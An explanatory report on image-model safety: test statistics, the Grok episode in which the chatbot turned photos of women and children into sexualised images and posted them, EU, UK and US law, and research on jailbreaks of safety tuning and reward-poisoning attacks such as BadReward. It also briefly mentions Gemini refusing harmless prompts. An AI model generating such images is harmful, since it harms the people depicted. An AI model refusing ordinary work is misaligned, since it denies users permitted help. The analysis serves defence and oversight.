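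Some of these categories are very small. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with one forbidden picture shown across 193 prompts, and those for extremism are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts. Even with no failures in 39 prompts, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 7%.

Outside testers often work with still fewer pictures. *Safety Evaluation of Google's Gemini Nano Banana Image Model*, a preprint, covers eight cases with 24 attempts and 21 pictures, and reports that the model frequently produced unsafe ones. That is too few pictures to estimate a precise rate. If 10 of the 21 were unsafe, the plausible range would run from about 28% to 68%. A small test can still prove that a weakness exists, which is often what an outside tester wants to know.

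The two kinds of test also count attempts differently. OpenAI's rates are per prompt or per picture, while an outsider may try several times and count the case as a success if any attempt works. If each attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of success, the same system would have a success rate of 3.2% over three attempts and 67% over 100.

The results also depend on how pictures are judged. OpenAI uses software to decide whether a picture breaks its own policies. For the preprint, two people classified each picture as safe, suggestive or explicit. OpenAI's policies might allow a suggestive picture, so the two methods could disagree about it even if neither made a mistake.

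Products also change after a test. According to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, researchers at Mindgard, a British AI security company, told the BBC in June 2026 that a simple prompt could make ChatGPT produce sexualised and violent pictures, and OpenAI replied that it had taken action. If the same prompt fails in a later test, the original finding may still have been correct.

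Even on the same day, the filters may differ depending on how a person accesses the model. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that the API blocked images that ChatGPT allowed, despite a setting for lighter moderation. This is one user's account, but it gives testers a good reason to record which version of the product they used and with what settings.

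## Grok's image editing and the response of regulators

Around New Year 2026, people on the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised pictures without their consent. The Grok account posted the results publicly. Elon Musk controls both X and Grok's developer, xAI (now called SpaceXAI). Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and the European Union banned AI systems that produce such material.

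Grok may not use a diffusion model. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* identifies its image generator as Aurora, which xAI introduced in 2024 as an autoregressive model. The case is still relevant to diffusion models because the main failures were in the limits on the model and the product built around it.

### From the edit button to the January restrictions

The complaints began after Grok gained an "edit image" button shortly before Christmas 2025. The button worked on any picture on the platform, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*, which draws on the news agency AFP.

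In the first days of January, the Grok account posted that xAI had "identified lapses in safeguards" and was "urgently fixing them", according to Briefly's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*. The chatbot generated this post. A language model can write a plausible apology without any information about what its developer has found, so the post is weak evidence of xAI's own view.

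X said through its Safety account that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

X then limited image editing to paying users. This reduced the number of users and made them easier to identify, but didn't change what the system would generate. On 14 January, X blocked edits worldwide that showed real people in revealing clothing, and blocked newly generated images of that kind where they were illegal.

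These restrictions applied to Grok on X. The standalone Grok app still made such edits about a week later, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. But Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, said in October that xAI had restricted the standalone service around the time the investigation opened in January. Both accounts can be true if the restriction came after Engadget's report or didn't always work.

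Later tests suggest that the restrictions were incomplete. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* notes that Reuters found Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when users said those people had not consented. NBC in April and WIRED in June also reported that such material was still being made or hosted.

### Where the figure of 6,700 images an hour comes from

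The most quoted count comes from Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher. She analysed the images the Grok account posted on X over 24 hours and identified about 6,700 an hour as sexually suggestive or "nudifying". Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) published the result on 7 January, and TechSpot dates the count to 5 and 6 January.

The figure is an average for one day near the height of the episode, so it can't be multiplied to cover several weeks. It includes suggestive pictures that may have been legal, but leaves out everything people made in the standalone app or on Grok's website. Heise's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* cites a WIRED report that the material on the website was even more problematic.

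Some later accounts changed the figure. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* dates the count to late December and gives the average as a maximum. TechSpot reports that the other leading sites for such content averaged 79 images an hour combined, which makes Grok's output about 85 times as large. Heise rounds this up to almost 100 times.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports two later, larger estimates, one from the New York Times and one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. The hourly averages for these two in the table are calculated from their totals.

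| Source | Period | What it counted | Total | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 24 hours | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 161,000 | 6,700 |
| New York Times | 9 days | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million | At least 8,300 |
| CCDH | 11 days | Sexualised images of men, women and children | About 3 million | About 11,400 |

The CCDH used AI to help examine a sample of 20,000 images and classified 12,995 (65%) as sexualised. It then applied that share to the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had made in the period. If the sample was random, chance could shift the total by only about 1%. Classifier errors or a different definition of "sexualised" could shift it much more.

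The same method gave an estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children. This estimate is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The AI-assisted analysis also had to judge whether the people shown were likely to be children. The opinion article *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports the estimate as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. However, the CCDH's figure is not a minimum, and some of the images it counted may not meet the legal definition.

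These uncertainties don't affect the main conclusion. Three estimates with different periods and definitions all put the output at thousands of images an hour.

### Why following the prompt was the problem

An image-editing model takes a picture and a written instruction. If the instruction is to make a coat red, the model should change the coat and leave the face, pose and background alone. A model that does this well is useful for ordinary photographs, but it can also make a harmful edit more convincing because the person stays recognisable.

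Many of the edits on X would probably count as successes by the measures of prompt following described earlier, so a better text encoder or reward model would not have prevented the harm. Google's Gemini had nearly the opposite problem in 2024, when it made changes that users had not requested and refused harmless prompts.

Briefly reports that Grok has written rules that override any other instructions and forbid it to help with certain requests. According to the article's headline, Grok also assumes that people who seek images of underage girls have good intent. A written rule works only if the language model identifies requests that break it, and assuming good intent makes the model more likely to allow doubtful requests.

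A separate check on the finished picture can work without inferring intent. If X had such a check in late December, it either allowed this kind of picture or missed a great many of them. The restriction of 14 January introduced a new rule about revealing clothing, which suggests that X had allowed at least some of these pictures until then.

The product's design made abuse easier. Many image generators require users to find and upload a photograph, but X already had the photographs, and the editing button let users alter pictures of strangers, who had no say in it. People who would never have visited a specialised website could alter such pictures in an app they used every day.

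The Grok account posted its results in public replies, so a user who generated a harmful picture published it in the same step, and the victim's followers could see it. With a private image generator, the user would have had to share the picture separately.

Filters alone can't fully make up for a design that invites harmful requests, because they miss some harmful images, and more requests mean more misses. If filters had missed 3.9% of the 3 million images counted by the CCDH, the same share that OpenAI's two checks missed in the standard mode of Images 2.0, about 117,000 would still have got through in 11 days. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI tested other kinds of content and some of the images the CCDH counted may not have been forbidden.

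X could have limited the damage without changing the model, for example by allowing people to edit only their own pictures or by returning the results privately. Either restriction would also have prevented some harmless uses, such as a joke edit of a friend's holiday photograph.

### What xAI has not explained, and its case

The public knows what the image-editing button allowed, roughly how many images people made with it and when X restricted it. xAI has not explained which version of its model handled the edits, which checks ran on the prompts and images, how often those checks blocked something, or how it tested the feature before launch. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a filter was missing, which engineers would need to fix, or whether a working filter was enforcing a lenient policy, which management would need to change.

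Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She contrasts this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. The team's small size is consistent with weak safeguards, but it is not enough to identify the fault that led to these images.

xAI has a reasonable case that users are responsible for what they prompt. A user chose the photograph and wrote the instruction in each case, and the same tool could make harmless edits. Criminal law in many countries also punishes the person who creates or shares such pictures. X restricted the feature about three weeks after it appeared, and xAI limited the standalone service even though Ofcom had no power to investigate the creation of images there. A permissive policy on adult content isn't unlawful in itself, since the new EU ban doesn't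 cover nude pictures of people who don't exist.

The argument that users are responsible is weaker as an account of the whole episode. Punishment comes after the pictures have spread, and X can't easily pursue thousands of users an hour. X also controlled the editing button, the filters and the account that published the results, so once the misuse was obvious, it was much better placed than any individual user to stop it.

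### Investigations and lawsuits up to December 2026

Ofcom opened its investigation into X in January under the UK's Online Safety Act. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Nine months later, Ofcom had not reached a decision. It said in its 14 October update that it had gathered extensive information on how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X responded to those reports. It would now decide whether X had complied with its duties. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to believe that X did not, it will issue a provisional view, to which X can respond before a final decision.

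The investigation has already led to changes, including some that have little to do with edited photographs. Ofcom found that accounts without a verified age could still see pornography on X in some circumstances, and X changed its service. SpaceXAI also blocked people with UK internet addresses from generating, viewing or sharing pornography with standalone Grok, and restricted sexually explicit conversations with its companion chatbots.

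Regulators in the European Union opened investigations into X under both the Digital Services Act and data protection law, Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* reports. The European Commission supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, and its investigation was still open in early December, according to Vergnolle.

Very large platforms must assess the risks of their services every year. X had published three of these assessments. None covered Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission agrees, it could find X in breach for failing to assess Grok, without having to establish how each image was made. X may argue for a narrower reading of the law, and the Commission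 has not yet ruled on this question.

The first reaction in North America was less forceful than in Europe. On 19 January, Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) described the tool as still operating in the United States with limited government intervention. By then, California's attorney general had opened an investigation into xAI and demanded that it stop the creation and distribution of such images. Canada's privacy commissioner had also extended an existing investigation of X and opened another into xAI to examine whether the companies had valid consent to use people's personal information in this way.

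xAI also faces private lawsuits. Vergnolle cites one that accuses xAI of training Grok on child sexual abuse material, and an amended complaint alleging that the company failed to adopt "industry-standard guardrails". She also cites a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value.

In the American cases, courts may have to decide who authored such an image. US law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but it is much less clear whether that protection covers an image that the platform's own AI generated and its own account posted.

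### The EU ban

Before the Grok affair, EU law dealt with such images mainly through rules on content, privacy and transparency (Euronews, 2026). No single law specifically prohibited the tools that made them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) banned these tools by amending the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament approved the regulation in June, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

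The ban covers realistic pictures, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, unless the person has explicitly consented. It also covers child sexual abuse material, where consent is irrelevant. For providers, meaning those who put an AI system on the market or into service, it applies in two situations:

- The system is intended to produce such material, as a "nudification" app is.
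- The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

The second situation matters most for general image generators. The regulation explicitly allows providers to develop a model that could draw a forbidden picture, but they must add safeguards. Its examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and pictures, and detecting abuse. These correspond closely to the safety tuning and filters described in the previous two sections.

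Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The regulation sets no maximum failure rate, and measured rates depend on the test prompts, so a provider and a regulator could easily disagree about whether a system complies. The Commission has published draft guidelines and will accept comments until 8 January 2027.

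The ban also applies to deployers, the AI Act's term for those who use a system under their own authority, but only if they use it to make such material. The definition excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons, so most of the users who prompted Grok on X would fall under national criminal law instead of the ban. This exclusion doesn't protect providers, because the regulation requires them to account for foreseeable misuse.

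National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. In June, one national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the practical arrangements for enforcement were not yet fully defined. When AI is built into a very large platform, as Grok is on X, the Commission has the powers of a market regulator and first looks at the platform's own risk assessment. X left Grok out of its assessments, which could also make the new ban harder to enforce.

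On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent nudification apps from spreading, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Individuals can also file complaints or go to court.

The ban would probably not have covered many of the images in the January counts, because it excludes realistic pictures of partly nude adults if the intimate parts are not visible. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically refused to generate nudity but complied with requests for revealing clothes. Estimates of "sexualised" images therefore don't measure how many images would now be illegal to produce. Pictures in revealing clothes can still humiliate their subjects and may break other laws.

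### US and UK law, and what each law governs

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI-made ones. It also requires platforms that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. The Act doesn't require the developer of an image model to add safeguards, and an image generator that shows its results only to the person who requested them may not count as a platform under the Act.

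In England and Wales, it is a crime to share an intimate image of an adult without their consent, even if the image is a realistic fake. It is also a crime to create such a fake without consent or ask someone else to create one. Making indecent images of children, including artificial ones that look like photographs, was already illegal. The UK's Online Safety Act requires online services to assess the risk of illegal content and act on it. On 9 September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

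Ofcom's investigation includes the Grok account on X, which the Act covers because other users can see what it posts. Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images within standalone Grok, even though the same model can produce the same images there, because of gaps in how the Act covers chatbots.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as amended | Providers, and organisations or professionals who use AI systems | The AI system and its safeguards; deliberate professional misuse |
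| EU Digital Services Act | Online services, with the strictest duties for the largest | The service that spreads the images |
| US Take It Down Act | Anyone who publishes the images; platforms that host users' posts | The user's act of publishing; removal by the service |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services where users can see each other's content, and search engines | The service and its handling of illegal content |
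| UK criminal law | Individuals | Creating, requesting or sharing an image |

EU lawmakers also reached a deal in June under which designing, adapting, possessing or distributing AI systems for producing child sexual abuse material would be punishable by up to two years in prison, The News reports. Member states would still have to write these offences into their own laws.

The EU ban targets the system before it produces an image, but EU law remains weaker on existing images. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) note in *Targeted and Ignored* that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing them, whereas the US and the UK now require removal within 48 hours. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that 50 members, including 46 women, were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Only eight had manipulated images online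 at the time. The others' names appeared on pages that linked them to image tools, in requests, or in search results for material that may have been deleted or may never have existed.

Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU, while the Digital Services Act imposes its strongest duties only on the largest platforms. They want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models too. The regulation applies to open releases, but the corrections it requires depend on how a system is distributed. SpaceXAI can change Grok's filters for every user in a day, whereas the developer of a downloadable model can't change the copies people already have.

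## Whether attack and defence research has kept pace

The EU's ban on nudification tools calls for providers to use state-of-the-art safeguards, so how far research on attacks and defences lags behind the image models matters. The lag differs between techniques and depends on whether it is measured from a technique's first paper or its first use in a product.

### When researchers first attacked each technique

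The lag between reward-based tuning and attacks that poison the reward depends on the starting date. The reinforcement-learning method DDPO appeared in May 2023, and the first known attack, Duan and colleagues' BadReward, followed 25 months later, in June 2025. But an attacker gains little from targeting a technique that no released model uses. ByteDance's report *Seedream 2.0* (2025) describes an image model that the company tuned in several rounds with its own reward models. ByteDance had added the model to its apps Doubao and Dreamina by early December 2024. Counted from that release, the lag was only six months.

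It is harder to establish when safety tuning began because developers disclose little about it. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* FAQ says the company trained the model to resist attempts to create unsafe content, but doesn't explain how. The table gives the earliest dates that the papers, surveys and developers' documents support, though earlier examples may exist.

| Technique | First paper | First reported use in a released model | First attack study | First defence against such attacks |
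|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written captions | 2023 (DALL·E 3) | September 2023 (DALL·E 3) | By 2026, on the models that write captions | None known |
| Safety tuning | March 2023 (ESD) | June 2024 (Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, method undisclosed) | 2023 (P4D) | 2024 (AdvUnlearn) |
| Training on a learned reward | April 2023 (ImageReward) | December 2024 (Seedream 2.0) | June 2025 (BadReward) | None specific to image models known |
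| Diffusion-DPO | November 2023 | March 2024 (Stable Diffusion 3) | By 2026 (BadReward) | None specific to image models known |
| Flow-GRPO | May 2025 | August 2025 (Qwen-Image) | By 2026 (BadReward) | None specific to image models known |

The last two attack dates are vague because Duan and colleagues have revised their paper. The current version lists image models from December 2025 and uses GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model, to judge images, so its tests of Diffusion-DPO and Flow-GRPO may be newer than June 2025.

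Researchers attacked safety tuning within months and published a hardened version the next year. The first attack on preference tuning came much later, probably in part because it takes more work. A researcher can attack an erased model with only a copy of it and a program that searches for prompts, but studying poisoned preferences requires building a dataset, training a reward model on it and then tuning an image model. The idea was available earlier, since Rando and Tramèr had poisoned the preference data of language models in 2023.

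### How many released models use preference tuning

Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 popular image models released between July 2023 and December 2025 to find out whether their developers used preference tuning.

| Preference tuning | Models |
|---|---|
| Reported | Qwen-Image, Seedream 4.0, HunyuanImage 3.0, Z-Image Turbo, LongCat-Image |
| Marked as not used | SDXL, DALL·E 3, Imagen 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 Kontext |
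| Unclear | Imagen 4, FLUX.2, Gemini 3 Pro Image, GPT Image 1.5 |

Every model in the survey with a public technical report since August 2025 is in the first row, but there are only five of them, from four Chinese companies. The unclear models come from Google, OpenAI and the German company Black Forest Labs. The survey is good evidence that preference tuning has become normal among developers who publish their methods, but it can't show what the others do.

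Duan and colleagues found no explicit report of preference tuning before May 2025 among the 14 models in their survey, and they mark Stable Diffusion 3.5 as not using it. This also appears to conflict with *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, in which Liu, Shao and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 3 already used Diffusion-DPO.

In the original Stable Diffusion 3 paper, from March 2024, Esser and colleagues applied Diffusion-DPO to the 2-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the model. They trained small added matrices instead of all the weights, for 4,000 steps on the smaller model and 2,000 on the larger. When they showed people images for 128 prompts, with roughly three votes per comparison, people preferred the tuned versions for both prompt following and general quality.

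The fine-tuning data for the public release also included 3 million preference images, alongside 30 million pictures chosen for their quality, according to the model card for Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*. The weights went online on 12 June 2024, judging by the upload record in Dango233's *Update README.md*. The model card doesn't name the training method, so the evidence that the downloadable model went through Diffusion-DPO is strong but indirect.

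The two surveys disagree less than they seem to, because Duan and colleagues' sample includes Stable Diffusion 3.5 but not version 3. Their label of "not used" for 3.5 is still doubtful, and "unclear" would be better. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how much developers disclose, links the model to the paper on version 3 and describes its model card as mostly instructions for running the model. Microsoft Azure's catalogue entry for *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large* describes the training data only in general terms.

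The sample also omits two ByteDance models that used preference tuning, Seedream 2.0 and Seedream 3.0. The second, described in the *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), reached the company's apps in early April 2025. So developers reported preference tuning at least 17 months before August 2025, although it became the norm among published models only later.

Liu, Shao and colleagues overstate what tuning did for Stable Diffusion 3 when they call it pivotal to beating DALL·E 3 on benchmarks such as GenEval. In Esser and colleagues' results, the largest model scored 0.68 on GenEval before tuning, already just above DALL·E 3's 0.67. Tuning with Diffusion-DPO raised the score to 0.71 at the same image size. The counting score rose from 0.66 to 0.73, but the positioning score fell from 0.40 to 0.34.

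### Which image models researchers test

A result on an old model may not apply to a new one, so the age of the models tested matters as much as the paper's date. The table compares some of the alignment, attack and defence papers from the earlier sections.

| Paper | Purpose | Image models tested | Release of the newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban and colleagues (2026) | Alignment | FLUX.2 dev, Ideogram-4 | November 2025 or later |
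| Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) | Alignment | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Qwen-Image-2512, FLUX.2-klein | December 2025 or later |
| Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) | Alignment | Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL | July 2023 |
| Flow-GRPO (2025) | Alignment | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | October 2024 |
| BadReward (2025, since revised) | Attack | SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | October 2024 |
| Ahn and Jung (2025) | Defence | Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX.1 | 2024 |
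| Yousaf and colleagues (2026) | Defence | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 | 2022 |

In this small selection, the newest models appear only in alignment papers. The attack and defence papers use no models newer than 2024, and Yousaf and colleagues tuned their defence for models more than three years old. Some alignment research also uses older models. Xu, Li and colleagues published in 2026 but tested nothing newer than SDXL. Older models take less compute to train, and new methods are easier to compare with earlier ones when they're tested on the same model.

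Some of the data behind reward models is also a few years old. The collection that Ma and colleagues built for HPSv3 in 2025 includes between 46,000 and 50,000 pictures from each of five image generators, among them SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX.1 dev.

Attack researchers had good reason to concentrate on Stable Diffusion at first, because it was the system most people used. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues cite an estimate that it had produced over 12 billion images, or 80% of the AI images on the internet. Most of the attacks and defences they review use it. Stable Diffusion is much less dominant in 2026, so a weakness in it affects a smaller share of users.

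BadReward's choice of models has a different drawback. Duan and colleagues chose SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to represent an older and a newer architecture, but their survey puts both in the row for models without preference tuning. The team therefore did the tuning itself, on models whose developers had not reported any. It did not attack any of the five models in the survey's first row, even though developers can download one of them, Qwen-Image, and tune it further.

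The attack's reward models, built on CLIP and BLIP, have an even older design. ByteDance used CLIP as the reward model for Seedream 2.0 but switched to vision-language models for Seedream 3.0. These models receive an instruction phrased as a question, and the probability that they answer "Yes" is the reward. ByteDance increased their size from 1 billion to more than 20 billion parameters and found that the larger models modelled rewards better. Seedream 3.0 was in use two months before BadReward first appeared.

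### How much research there is

Nobody has counted alignment, attack and defence papers by the same method, which should be the simplest way to compare them. The closest count is from a Google Scholar search in January 2026, in which Liu, Shao and colleagues found that 6.5% of alignment studies concerned diffusion models and 93.5% concerned language models.

Much of that difference arises because there are more papers on language models altogether. In the same search, diffusion models accounted for 10.6% of all papers on the two kinds of model. If the searches are comparable, a paper on diffusion models was about 59% as likely to concern alignment as a paper on language models:

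(6.5 / 10.6) / (93.5 / 89.4) = 0.59

Alignment therefore gets less attention in research on diffusion models, but the imbalance is much smaller than 6.5% against 93.5% suggests.

Even this estimate is rough. The survey's footnote gives the source and date of the figures but not the search terms. "Alignment" can also mean matching the features of two networks, or matching pictures with text, so the figures may include papers unrelated to preferences or safety. They may also include papers on diffusion models that generate sound or molecules rather than pictures. The search didn't cover attacks or defences, so it can't show whether research on them has kept pace.

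One branch of alignment research has grown fast. Liu, He and Li count more than 200 papers as successors to Flow-GRPO, all of which have appeared since mid-2025. Even if only a quarter of them dealt with still images, that would be about 50 papers on improving one family of training methods.

The surveys of attacks don't provide a comparable count. Zhang, Hu and colleagues selected papers by hand for quality and novelty, so their survey doesn't count everything published.

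*Responsible Diffusion* (Wei et al., September 2025) compares its coverage with that of three earlier surveys across ten threats, including backdoors, jailbreaks, biased images and prompt theft. The earlier surveys covered six, three and one of the ten, at least in part. The list omits the poisoning of preference data or reward models, although BadReward, an attack of this kind, had appeared three months earlier. The omission suggests that researchers had not yet recognised preference data as a separate target. It doesn't prove that they had ignored such attacks, because a survey could treat them as a kind of backdoor.

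### Three readings of the evidence

One interpretation is that defences lag behind attacks. The strongest evidence comes from safety tuning, where attacks on models with erased concepts came before the defences designed to resist them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues concluded in 2024 that existing defences were not adequately equipped for adversarial attacks. In 2025, Wei and colleagues still described countermeasures as being at an early stage.

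Later results weaken this reading for prompt attacks. The best of the newer defences stop nearly all the prepared attacks tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Adaptive attacks and further training can still get around some safety tuning, but defenders are much closer to matching attackers than they were in 2024, at least on the old models that both sides use. The reading still fits poisoned preferences well, because none of the defences that Duan and colleagues tested or considered closes the gap they found.

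A second reading is that alignment research has moved faster than research on attacks and defences. The evidence comes mainly from preference tuning. Developers reported using it in March 2024, 15 months before the first poisoning study. By the end of 2025, all five recent models with public reports in Duan and colleagues' survey used it. Researchers wrote more than 200 papers building on Flow-GRPO in roughly the period when BadReward began the study of poisoning. ByteDance also moved to a new kind of reward model before anyone had published an attack on the old kind for images.

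This is the best-supported reading for preference data and reward models, but not for the whole field, since attacks on safety tuning appeared in its first year. Most successors to Flow-GRPO change how training uses a reward, so a large number of alignment papers doesn't mean that more of the system is exposed. An attack on the reward model itself could affect many of these methods at once, so counting papers may understate the value of one good study of such an attack.

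The third reading is that attack studies overstate the danger because they test old, open models without the protections a product has. The numbers partly support this. Known attacks succeeded about two-thirds of the time on untuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, whereas Images 2.5 showed a forbidden picture for roughly 1% of the prompts in OpenAI's own test. The tests differed too much for a direct comparison, but a company that checks both prompts and finished pictures clearly stops many requests that a model without those checks would fulfil.

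BadReward has a similar weakness, because the version that uses doctored images requires a copy of the network it targets. Its success rate against a private reward model with 20 billion parameters is unknown.

A test's age alone is a poor reason to dismiss its results, though. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium came out 15 months after SDXL and has a different architecture, yet BadReward's average success was almost the same on both, at about 69% and 71%. Old tests can also understate a danger. OpenAI added biological checks to Images 2.0 because it can draw legible instructions, which older models could hardly do.

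A closed product is not always better protected than an open model. Grok's users, for example, made sexualised pictures of real people without needing any of the techniques in the attack papers.
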